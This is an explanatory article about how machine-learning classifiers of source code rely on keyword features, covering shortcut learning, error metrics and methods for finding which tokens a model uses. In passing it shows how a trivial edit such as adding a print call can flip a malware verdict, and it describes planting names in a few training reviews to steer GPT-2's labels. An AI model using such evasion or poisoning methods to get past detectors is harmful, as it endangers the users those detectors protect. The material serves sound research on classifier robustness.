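# Keyword Features in Source-Code Classifiers and Their Consequences for Security

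## How a classifier reads source code

A source-code classifier is a program that assigns a piece of code to one of a few classes, such as vulnerable or safe, malicious or benign, or written by a person or by a machine. To build one, developers collect labeled examples, and a machine-learning algorithm searches for patterns that separate the classes. Most of these classifiers analyze the text of a program without running it. They receive the text as tokens, the smallest units of input, each of which is a keyword, a name, a symbol or a piece of one. A keyword feature is a token, or a short run of tokens, whose presence or count affects the classification. An import line or a print call can be a keyword feature, even though neither is harmful by itself.

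### One script, three classifiers

Take a Python script of three lines:

```python
import requests
reply = requests.get("https://example.org/status")
print(reply.status_code)
```

The script loads `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages. It then fetches one page and displays the status code the server sent back (usually 200, for success). It changes no files and sends no personal data, so a classifier for malicious code should label it benign.

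The simplest classifier works from word counts. Software splits the text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, then counts the resulting words: two each for `requests` and `reply`, and one each for `import`, `get`, `https`, `example`, `org`, `status`, `print` and `status_code`. The model's only input is these ten counts, plus a zero for every other word in its vocabulary. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a model of this type on vulnerable functions using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree tests a few counts, such as whether `print` is above zero, and adds a number to a running score. The training algorithm builds each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The model converts the total score into a probability and outputs "malicious" if it passes a threshold, often 0.5. Because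 the model ignores word order, shuffling the script's twelve words would leave the output unchanged, even though the result would no longer be a program.

Neural networks for code do keep the order, and they need a tokenizer to split the text first. A compiler's tokenizer follows the grammar of the language, so `x+1` always yields three tokens. Language models use learned tokenizers instead. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) explains that the algorithm starts from single characters or bytes and merges those that often occur together in a large body of text, so the boundaries follow frequency rather than grammar. In its example, `.factorial` is split into `.factor` and `ial`, but adding a space after the dot, which doesn't change what the program does, yields a dot and the whole word `factorial`. Such mismatches are common. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that, in code sampled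 from six programming languages, at least half of the punctuation marks ended in the middle of a longer token with every tokenizer tested except Gemma's (17%). In the script above, the bracket and quotation mark after `get` may well be one token. Very frequent words such as `import` and `print` usually have their own token.

CodeBERT is the usual example of a code encoder, a network that turns a sequence of tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) gave it 125 million adjustable parameters and trained it on functions from six programming languages, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. This training uses no security labels. The network learns to fill in hidden tokens and to spot tokens that another model has swapped in. To fine-tune it for a specific task, a developer then adds a small output layer and continues training on labeled examples.

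A special marker is placed before the tokens of the three-line script, and the whole sequence passes through the network. The network produces one vector per token. Each vector reflects the surrounding tokens, so `get` after `requests` has a different vector from `get` elsewhere. The output layer uses only the marker's vector, which represents the whole sequence, to compute a score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2.0 for benign and 0.5 for malicious would give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. The input is limited to 512 tokens, so longer files have to be cut or split.

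A large language model predicts the next token of a text, and a suitable prompt turns that prediction into a classification. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) uses this method to detect machine-generated code. The prompt contains the code between two delimiters, the question of whether a machine generated it, and an answer template with one blank for a 0 or a 1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at the blank. The system keeps only the scores for "0" and "1" and uses the higher-scoring token as the label. The team also fine-tuned the models, using the training signal only from that position.

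A language model can also classify code without fine-tuning, by giving its verdict in a written answer. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* and found that the prompt strongly affected the results. The models' average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1, explained below) was 0.74 with a plain question and 0.23 when the prompt also contained worked examples. The detection test used 103 files, only ten of them malicious, so the exact figures deserve little weight, although a gap that wide is harder to attribute to chance.

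### The text of a program and its behavior

What makes a program malicious or vulnerable is what happens when it runs. The classifiers above receive only its text, and text and behavior come apart in both directions. Here is the script again, rewritten:

```python
import sys
import requests as web
answer = web.get("https://example.org/status")
sys.stdout.write(str(answer.status_code) + "\n")
```

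The rewritten program fetches the same page and displays the same number, but it no longer contains `print` or `reply` and has half a dozen new words. A semantics-preserving change alters a program's text but not its behavior. Renaming a variable is the simplest example. Li and colleagues applied 24 rules of this kind, all about spacing or naming style, to the inputs of nine language models. Among the inputs that a rule altered, the model's output flipped between correct and incorrect about 9% of the time for naming rules and 8% for spacing rules. These rates show that layout alone can change a model's output, but they do not apply directly to security verdicts because the models were fixing, summarizing and translating code.

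Now the reverse case:

```python
def share(total, parts):
    return total // parts
```

A function that divides by its argument `parts` crashes when `parts` is zero. It is safe in a program that checks the value first, but if a program passes it unchecked user input, any user can crash the program. The function's tokens are identical in both cases. Risse and colleagues give a real example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, where a function that divides by an argument named `num_splits` is labeled "vulnerable" in a research dataset. Whether a caller can ever pass zero depends on the rest of the program, so a classifier that receives only the function cannot determine this, however large the model.

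### Spurious features and distribution shift

Suppose a team trains a malware classifier on harmless scripts from programming tutorials and malicious scripts from real attacks. Tutorial scripts often print their results, while attackers who want to stay unnoticed print very little. The token `print` then separates the two classes well, even though it has no bearing on whether a script does harm. It is a spurious feature, which means that it correlates with the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means, so it fails when the data change.

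This is also called a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. One example is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal marker in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The usual test on a random, held-back part of the data could not have exposed the problem, because the training and test scans would come from the same hospitals.

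Security classifiers can also learn shortcuts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intrusion detector trained on attacks that come mostly from one region of the network. The detector may learn a range of addresses instead of anything about attacks. In ordinary text, the shortcuts can be even simpler. *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2021) points to question marks and words like "can" and "to" as cues that two questions mean the same thing.

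Some keyword features are relevant to malice. A program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, so using a network library is weak evidence that a program is malicious. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation that is spurious for one purpose may be a valid signal for another, and they advise stating the purpose first. Importing `requests`, for example, is much better evidence that a program can reach the internet than that it is malicious. The detector in *MalGuard* (2025) had this problem. Of 31 harmless Python packages that it wrongly flagged, 25 were test demos full of calls that fetch web pages or start other programs.

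Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Berdichevsky and colleagues trained on solutions to algorithmic problems in C++, Python and Java, then added other languages and research and production code for the final test. Their best model scored 0.996 on data like the training set and 0.789 on the final test. A smaller model scored almost as high on the first, at 0.991, but fell to 0.450 on the final test. A drop this large means that something the model relied on did not carry over to the new data, though it does not show which tokens were responsible.

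### Counting errors

Those scores are macro F1, one of six measures that recur in this field. One set of counts can illustrate all six. Berdichevsky and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model they had not fine-tuned, on 100,000 snippets, of which 52,305 were machine-generated and 47,695 human-written. It flagged 1,990 snippets as machine-generated, and 1,810 of those were. The "positive" class is whatever the detector looks for, here machine-generated code.

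| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of negatives (human-written code) wrongly flagged | 180 / 47,695 = 0.4% |
| False negative rate | Share of positives (machine-generated code) missed | 50,495 / 52,305 = 96.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly positive | 1,810 / 1,990 = 91% |
| Recall | Share of positives that the detector flags | 1,810 / 52,305 = 3.5% |
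| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.91 × 0.035 / (0.91 + 0.035) = 0.07 |
| Macro F1 | F1 for each class, averaged with equal weight | (0.07 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.36 |

This detector is close to useless despite its 91% precision, because it misses nearly everything it should detect. Its F1 is low because the harmonic mean of precision and recall stays near the lower of the two. Its macro F1 is higher because that score also averages in the human class, where the model gets 0.65 by labeling almost everything human-written.

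Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be worse than useless. Risse and colleagues mention a dataset in which 95.5% of the functions carry the label "secure", so a program that answers "secure" every time reaches an accuracy of 95.5% and finds nothing. High recall can deceive as well. She, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence*, recount a test of vulnerability detection on realistic data, where recall was 91% and F1 only 18%. Those two numbers together imply a precision of about 10%, or nine false alarms in every ten. (Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful items among everything scanned.)

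Some of these measures are not available outside the laboratory. *MalGuard* scanned 64,348 newly uploaded packages and flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%. Its recall is unknown because reviewers did not check the other 64,204 packages.

### What an error costs

Four security tasks rest on classifiers of this kind, and the price of a mistake differs from one to the next.

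In vulnerability detection, a miss leaves a flaw in the product for an attacker to find, while a false alarm takes up developers' time. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Developers there need 10 to 20 minutes to check each alarm, so the false ones alone would take 55 to 109 hours. These alarms came from a rule-based tool rather than a trained classifier, but a developer has to read the code either way.

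Detectors of malicious scripts and apps protect the machine on which the code is about to run. A missed detection lets the attacker's code run, while a false alarm blocks tools that administrators use for legitimate work.

Malicious packages are software packages published in a registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, to harm those who install them. A single missed package can affect many people. Ryan and colleagues cite litellm, a popular Python package into which attackers put code that collected cloud credentials, with an estimated 40,000 affected downloads. But registry administrators have little time to check false alarms. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) reports that PyPI's administrators said they could spare about 20 minutes a week for malware reports, against some 20,000 new releases, and considered even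 a false positive rate of 0.01% too high. According to *One Detector Fits All* (2025), PyPI introduced its own scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. The newer detector in that paper, tuned to a false positive rate of 0.1%, raised 81 false alarms in 37 days. Keeping false alarms that low meant missing more than half of the malicious packages present; the detector found 92, or 43%.

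False positives in detecting machine-generated code affect people, because teachers and employers may use a detector to judge whether a student or an applicant did the work. The system in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) had a recall of 0.760 on human-written code, which means it labeled nearly one in four human-written snippets as machine-generated. The paper therefore calls for human review before any consequential decision.

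## How a keyword becomes evidence for a label

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how an ordinary word acquires a weight. During training, the model counts how often each token appears in malicious and benign scripts. The token's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in malicious scripts to its frequency in benign ones. To classify a new script, the model adds up the weights of its tokens. A positive total means that the script looks more like the malicious examples than the benign ones.

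### One print call

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign scripts and records whether each imports a network library and whether it contains a print call.

| Feature | Malicious | Benign | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network import | 600 | 150 | 4 | +1.39 |
| No network import | 400 | 850 | 0.47 | −0.75 |
| Print call | 100 | 500 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
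| No print call | 900 | 500 | 1.8 | +0.59 |

In this version of the model, a missing token also has a weight, because its absence is more common in one class than in the other.

Suppose the team considers a new script equally likely to be malicious or benign before looking inside. The script imports the network library and has no print call. Its odds of being malicious are 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 to 1, which is a probability of 7.2/8.2, or 88%. (Multiplying the ratios is the same as adding their logarithms.) The author then adds a print call that displays "done". The script still contacts the same server and sends the same data, but the odds fall to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the verdict changes to benign.

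Equal priors rarely match real use. If one script in 1,000 is malicious, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the probability that the first version is malicious drops from 88% to 0.7%. The print call divides the odds by nine whatever the prior.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats tokens as independent within each class, but code that imports `requests` usually also calls `get`. If two tokens always occur together and each has a ratio of 4, naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 16, although the second token adds no information. Classifiers that fit all their weights together, such as neural networks, can correct for these duplicates. Training does not correct the weight of `print`, because `print` calls are five times as common in the benign scripts in the training data.

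The ratio also ignores how many scripts contain the token. A token found in three malicious scripts and no benign ones has an infinite ratio, and developers usually add a small constant to every count to avoid this. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a significance test instead. For two equally common classes, the test computes z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n), where n is the number of examples with the token and p is the share of them that carry the label. In the invented example, z is 16.3 for `print` and only 1.7 for the token in three scripts. The test also flags very common words that are only slightly more common under one label. In a dataset of English sentence pairs, "for" and "to" had the strongest link to one of the three labels. A language model fine-tuned on those pairs had learned such links. When given a single word as its whole input, it assigned the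 linked label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for high-z words than for low-z words. On a second dataset, with a different model, the gap was only 2 points.

### Where the difference in frequency comes from

The calculation is the same whatever made the frequencies differ. In security, one common reason is that harmful and harmless code come from different places. Arp and colleagues examined AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of randomly drawn apps come from Google Play, the official store, but 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who draws both classes at random therefore gets mostly Google Play apps in the harmless class and mostly apps from Chinese stores in the harmful class.

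To measure the effect of taking benign and malicious apps from different sources, Arp and colleagues trained two malware detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. Recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846 for one detector and from 0.883 to 0.734 for the other. Accuracy barely changed (from 0.994 to 0.980 for the first), because ten in every eleven apps were benign. Recall may have fallen partly because malware that got past Google's checks is harder to recognize. But the address `play.google.com`, which indicates where an app came from, was among the five strongest signs of a benign app. Arp and colleagues also found at least some sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real population, in 90% of the 30 security papers they reviewed.

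The age of the scripts can also create a gap. Python 2 had a web library called `urllib2`, which Python 3 dropped. If a team takes its benign scripts from old tutorials and its malicious ones from last year's attacks, `urllib2` becomes evidence that a script is harmless.

Script length can also turn a keyword into evidence for a label. Suppose every line of code, malicious or benign, has a 1% chance of containing a print call. A 40-line script then has a 33% chance of containing one, and a 400-line script has a 98% chance. If the malicious scripts in a collection are short and the benign ones long, the presence of `print` separates the classes even though both groups of programmers use it at the same rate per line.

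Authorship can similarly bias the ratio. If one attacker wrote 300 of the 1,000 malicious scripts, that person's favorite library or commenting habit gets a high ratio. Obfuscation also frequently causes bias when most obfuscated scripts in a collection are malicious.

Gardner and colleagues reduce all such biases to one number. In a population where a token has no connection with the label, half of the scripts containing it are malicious. The people collecting the data discard each malicious script containing the token with probability r, for whatever reason. For every benign script with the token, 1 − r malicious ones remain, so the benign share is 1/(2 − r). Without bias (r = 0), this is 50%. At r = 0.8 it is 83%, the same share as in the invented example, where 500 of the 600 scripts with a print call are benign. The share does not depend on the number of scripts, so collecting ten times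 as much data in the same way leaves it at 83% and only makes the false link look more certain. Such biases may also produce single tokens that accidentally flip a verdict.

### Why neural networks learn easy features first

A neural network has no table of ratios. Its training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly changes each of them a little in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent. Logistic regression, in effect a network with a single layer, shows why common keywords gain from this. Add a third feature to the invented example: code that reads saved browser passwords and sends them to a server, present in 20 malicious scripts and no benign ones. If all weights start at zero, the model gives every script a probability of 50%, so its error is +0.5 on each malicious script and −0.5 on each benign one. The first step changes each weight in proportion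 to the sum of the errors over the scripts with that feature:

- network import: 0.5 × (600 − 150) = 225
- print call: 0.5 × (100 − 500) = −200
- password theft: 0.5 × (20 − 0) = 10

Naive Bayes would give password theft the largest weight of the three. Gradient descent changes that weight least at first, and the other two change at least 20 times as much. The password-theft weight keeps growing in later steps, but only slowly once the keywords alone classify most of those 20 scripts correctly, because little error remains.

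Theory extends this to larger networks, under simplifying assumptions. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) split what a network learns into independent patterns, each learned at a speed set by a number λ (its eigenvalue). After training time t, the remaining error on a pattern is e^(−ηλt) of the original, where η is the learning rate. By the time a pattern with λ = 10 has 1% of its error left, one with λ = 1 still has 63%. They prove that in a linear network, features shared by the largest groups of training examples have the largest λ. So when most examples in a class share a shortcut, the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps a larger influence on the output after training, as long as the examples within each group vary. In experiments on image datasets with more complex networks, shortcuts were also easier to learn than the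 intended features, even though they predicted the label less well.

The preference for simple features can be so strong that a network ignores all the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which every feature could predict the label perfectly on its own. A single straight cut separated the classes along one feature, but along the others the classes alternated in bands, so separating them took several cuts. The trained networks used only the first feature. Shuffling its values across examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the other features had no effect. The networks relied on the simple feature even when added noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex ones still allowed 100%. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined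 the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. Transformers, the type of network behind CodeBERT and large language models, have it too. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which the bias was so strong that transformers failed to learn the rule at all on some specially constructed noisy datasets.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposes that networks learn the simple statistics of their data first, starting with the difference between the class averages and then the way features vary together. For a classifier that receives word counts, the class averages are the keyword frequencies. Language models go through a similar sequence. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 saved training stages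 of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In all three architectures tested, the models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) instead measured how well such models predict artificial text that has only the word or word-pair frequencies of real text. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the models first got better at this and then worse, as they moved on to more complex patterns.

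These studies concern next-word prediction. For classifiers of English text, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ranked words by how strongly and how often they occur with a label. In 66% of the examples from one dataset, at least one of the three words that most influenced the classifier was in the top 5% of that ranking. This is less striking than it looks because the top of the ranking is mostly very common words and punctuation, which make up much of any sentence.

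Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) provide firmer evidence from a controlled experiment in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to label movie reviews as positive or negative, after inserting one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones. With the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the "negative" actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the "positive" actor's name. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name. Accuracy still dropped by 4 points when a name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its usual label only 80% of the time. Inside the model, a few components responded to the name and pushed the output toward a label before the model had processed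 the whole review.

A rare token can therefore also be an easy feature if it goes with one label consistently enough. How much simplicity and frequency each contribute is an open question. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the bias may be toward patterns that occur often in the data, and that simple patterns are favored because they tend to be frequent. All of this is indirect evidence for code classifiers, since the experiments used images, artificial data and English text.

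### Where keywords are the right evidence

A preference for simple features does no harm when a simple feature defines the label. Programming-language identification comes close to this case because a language's grammar fixes its keywords. A line such as `def total(x):` is valid in Python and invalid in Java, no matter who wrote it or when. Naive Bayes suits the task well, and *Enhancing Source Code Classification Effectiveness via Prompt Learning Incorporating Knowledge Features* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that used Bayesian classifiers to tell ten languages apart.

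*SCC* (2018) describes high accuracy on whole files as already established. Snippets are harder to classify. Ma and colleagues used about 224,000 snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The snippets were in 19 languages and typically about 30 tokens long. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the language of 79% of them correctly, compared with about 5% expected from guessing. CodeBERT reached 87%, and the method Ma and colleagues built on it reached 88%.

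They also sorted their method's errors into seven types. Almost half of the misclassified snippets were not code (for example, lists of web addresses). The next largest group was too short to classify, such as `BitSet ++= retUnique()`. Some snippets had no token specific to one language, and others mixed several languages. Two further groups were pseudo-code (an informal sketch of a program) and text that resembled code but was not valid in any language. Only the snippets in the seventh group had clear signs of their language and still received the wrong label, such as PHP code with the word `javascript` in a file path. So in most of these cases the keywords were missing or contradictory rather than misleading.

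Some of this comes from the data. According to *From Query to Usable Code* (2016), example code that mixes the syntax of several languages is common on Stack Overflow. Labels are also a problem, because many studies take them from the tags users attach to their questions. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) checked the posts behind 385 random snippets and found that only 64% named the language in their tags. Some Java snippets were tagged "Android" but not "Java".

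A classifier has to output a label even when a snippet contains no distinctive token. In *Predicting the Programming Language of Questions and Snippets of StackOverflow* (2018), a gradient boosting model frequently labeled very unclear snippets Objective-C, while a random forest labeled them TypeScript. These default labels reflect the model more than the snippet. Adding the title and text of the question raised accuracy by 14% over the snippet alone.

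### A test for legitimate keywords

The contrast between `def` and `print` suggests a test. Does the token's link to the label hold wherever the classifier will be used?

Gardner and colleagues take the stricter view that, in tasks that require understanding language, every link between a single word and a label is spurious, because even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They accept that the word helps if the only aim is to classify reviews accurately. Applied to code, the strict view would rule out nearly every keyword feature in malware detection, because almost any token can appear in a harmless program.

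Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together very different links between words and labels. Suppose both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise in a set of restaurant reviews. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with another dish also usually leaves the sentence's verdict unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein connects these observations by arguing that links without a causal basis are the most likely to fail in new data. The reverse error is also possible, since a word can matter without showing any link to the label, as "not" would if it were equally common in praise and complaints.

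In the malware example, `print` is like "pizza" because it has no bearing on harm, and the ratio could easily be reversed in another collection of scripts. `play.google.com` fails in the same way, since an app behaves the same whichever store distributes it. `def` passes because replacing it with the JavaScript keyword `function` produces code that Python cannot run.

The network import falls in between. Its link to malice has a cause, but the strength of that link depends on how many harmless programs also use the network. Suppose the team moves its classifier to a package registry where 600 of every 1,000 benign packages import a network library. If malicious packages still do so at the old rate, also 600 in 1,000, the correct ratio is 1 and the correct weight is zero, but the classifier still multiplies the odds by 4.

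Counts from the training data alone can't show whether a keyword is reliable evidence for a label. Eisenstein argues that nobody can define a spurious feature without knowledge of the subject, and for code that includes knowing who writes it. Restaurant reviewers have no interest in breaking the link between "amazing" and praise, but malware authors gain if a detector fails. They can hardly write a long Python program without Python's keywords, but they can add or remove a print call by changing one line. A token that is so easy to add or remove is weak evidence, even if its ratio has been stable in every dataset so far.

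## How to find out which tokens a classifier uses

A naive Bayes model has a weight for each token, so the weight for `print` can be looked up directly. CodeBERT has no such list, because whatever it has learned about `print` is spread across its parameters. Counting tokens in the training data doesn't show which ones a classifier uses either, since it may ignore a token that correlates with a label. Researchers have four kinds of test for this: attribution, program reduction, controlled edits and automated search for shortcut rules.

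### Attribution

An attribution method takes one program and its verdict and gives each token a number for its share in that verdict. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, only needs to be able to query the classifier. It makes many copies of the program, removes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's probability for every copy. Then it fits a linear model to the results:

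p ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zⱼ is 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 otherwise, so wⱼ estimates how much word j adds to the probability. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. The weights therefore describe the classifier's behavior around this one program and may be wrong for other programs.

Most of the copies LIME makes by deleting random tokens are not valid programs, and a classifier trained on whole files may behave oddly on fragments. LIME's linear model also has no term for combinations of tokens. If `requests` and `get` are each enough for the classifier to label a file "malicious", removing only one doesn't change the result, and LIME may report a small weight for both. Because the deletions are random, two runs can rank the same tokens differently.

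LEMNA, a 2018 method by Wenbo Guo and colleagues, adapts the idea to security classifiers. It limits the total difference between neighboring weights, |w₂ − w₁| + |w₃ − w₂| + …, which pushes adjacent tokens toward a common weight. This suits code, where tokens such as `requests`, `.` and `get` work together, but it may also shift some of a decisive token's weight to irrelevant neighbors. LEMNA also fits a mixture of several linear models, which can follow a curved boundary between the classes more closely than one linear model can.

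Attention weights might give the same information with less work, since a transformer computes them anyway. The network updates each token's vector using a weighted average of the vectors of all tokens in the input, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran CodeBERT on more than 100,000 Java functions and measured how much attention each token received from the others, averaged over all layers. Among the Java keywords, modifiers such as `public`, `private` and `static` received the most, followed by `finally` and `return`. The branching keywords `if` and `switch` received less, although they are common and determine which code runs. The average weight was 0.0115 for `private` and 0.0007 for `interface`, the lowest of all keywords. (The exact ranking is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.0294 for `boolean`,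 also a Java keyword.) Whole statements differed less, with method signatures averaging 0.0041 and `case` statements 0.0023.

The attention measurements by Zhang and colleagues don't show that a vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT will overlook a missing `if` check. They examined the pre-trained network, before any fine-tuning for a security task, and an average over all layers can hide a single component that responds strongly to `if`. More generally, a large attention weight does not mean a large effect on the output, because the weight multiplies a vector that may be small or irrelevant to the label, and later layers can cancel its contribution. After the first layer, the vector at the position of `private` also contains information about the surrounding tokens. And since attention weights are never negative, they can't show which class a token makes more likely.

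Attention gives some evidence of which tokens matter. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose which tokens and statements to cut from the input, and they report comparable results on code search and code summarization with 40% less computation. But finding out whether a classifier needs a token requires testing it with that token removed.

### Program reduction

Program reduction also starts from one program and its verdict. It deletes as many tokens as possible without changing the verdict, and the output is the short program that remains. The usual algorithm, delta debugging, comes from software testing, where programmers use it to shrink an input that makes a program crash. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, adapted it to neural networks for code:

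1. Split the program into two parts.
2. Run the classifier on each part alone. If one part gets the original verdict, discard everything else and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out each part in turn and run the classifier on the rest. If the verdict holds, continue with the shorter program.
4. If no part can go, split the program into twice as many parts and return to step 2. Stop when the parts are single tokens and none of them can go.

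The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one of the remaining tokens changes the verdict. A shorter program with the same verdict may exist, because removing two tokens together might preserve the verdict even though removing either one alone changes it.

Rabin and colleagues tested four networks on two tasks. Code2vec and code2seq predicted the name of a Java method from its body, while a recurrent network and a transformer looked for a wrongly used variable in Python code. The tool had to keep the Java code grammatical and all the Python variables in place. Of the tokens it could remove, it removed an average of 62% for code2vec, 61% for code2seq, 94% for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer. The networks needed about as much of the program for correct predictions as for incorrect ones, with average reductions of 62.9% and 64.8%.

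One of their examples is this Android method, whose name code2vec predicted correctly:

```java
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

A programmer could guess the method's name, `onCreate`, from `super`, which suggests that the method extends one of the same name, or from `setContentView`, which is typical of Android. The tool deleted characters one at a time until it reached `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, which contains neither clue. code2vec still predicted `onCreate` with a probability of 0.79, so the call to another method named `onCreate` was enough for the prediction. During the deletions, the probability fell from 1.0 to 0.46 and then rose to 0.86, which shows that a network's output on mangled code can be erratic.

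For security, it matters whether the surviving tokens include the flaw. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applies reduction to vulnerability detectors and then checks whether the minimal program still contains the original vulnerability. If the vulnerability is gone but the detector still outputs "vulnerable", it must be relying on something else. The paper uses this check to derive "signal-aware recall", which measures how well a detector captures the real flaw. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) reports that the detectors in the 2020 study had picked up noise instead of the actual signals.

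The tokens left in a reduced program depend on the reduction tool as well as on the classifier. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour compared delta debugging with a reducer that follows the grammar of the language, so that every intermediate version is a valid program. The grammar-based tool removed 20% more tokens in half the time. However, the explanations differed when they reduced a method that code2seq had recognized as `main`. Deleting characters left the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting whole branches of the syntax tree left the method's signature. Each of these was enough for the prediction, so none can be called the only reason for it.

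Reducing many programs with the same label gives a more general picture. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour call a token "key" if it survives in at least half of the reduced programs for a label. With the grammar-based tool, the key tokens for `main` in code2seq were `void`, `String` and `args`. For `init` the only one was `void`, and for `get` there were none. They then renamed variables to see whether the key tokens mattered in the complete programs. Renaming any variable changed code2seq's prediction in 14% of cases, and renaming a key variable did so in 38%. (The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from renaming variables in programs that were already reduced.)

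Reduction can also be used to check whether a model's attention falls on the tokens it needs. In the 2021 experiments, Rabin and colleagues compared the tokens that survived reduction with an equally large set of tokens that had received the most attention. The overlap was 64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the transformer. Even a random selection would have matched a good part of the code2vec tokens, because the reduced programs kept more than a third of their tokens. Rabin and colleagues describe code2vec's attention as a poor guide to the essential tokens.

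Reducing a program cannot isolate a feature that belongs to no particular token. Rabin and colleagues give the number of lines as an example. If a classifier relied on it, the program would be difficult to reduce or would leave a remnant that is hard to interpret.

### Controlled edits

For a controlled edit, the researcher makes the same semantics-preserving change to a large number of programs, runs the classifier before and after, and counts the differences:

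changed predictions (%) = 100 × (edited programs with a new prediction) / (all edited programs)

Unlike deleting tokens, edits such as renaming a variable yield programs that someone could have written. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) made six kinds of edit to Java methods, producing 2.8 million edited versions. They tested code2vec, code2seq and GGNN, a network whose input also includes links between variables and where they are used. In one case, renaming the variable `other` to `var0` changed code2vec's prediction from `compareTo` to `getCount`. The table gives the share of predictions that changed for three of the edits.

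| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an unused string variable | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Rename a variable | 45% | 48% | 33% |
| Swap two independent statements | 65% | 43% | 29% |

These rates overstate the danger to a two-class classifier. The networks choose among a huge number of method names, so a small edit can easily move them from one wrong name to another. Before the edits, incorrect predictions were 2.8 times as common as correct ones, and the edits also changed them more often. For GGNN, the edits changed between 31% and 62% of the incorrect predictions, depending on the edit and dataset, but between 2% and 9% of the correct ones.

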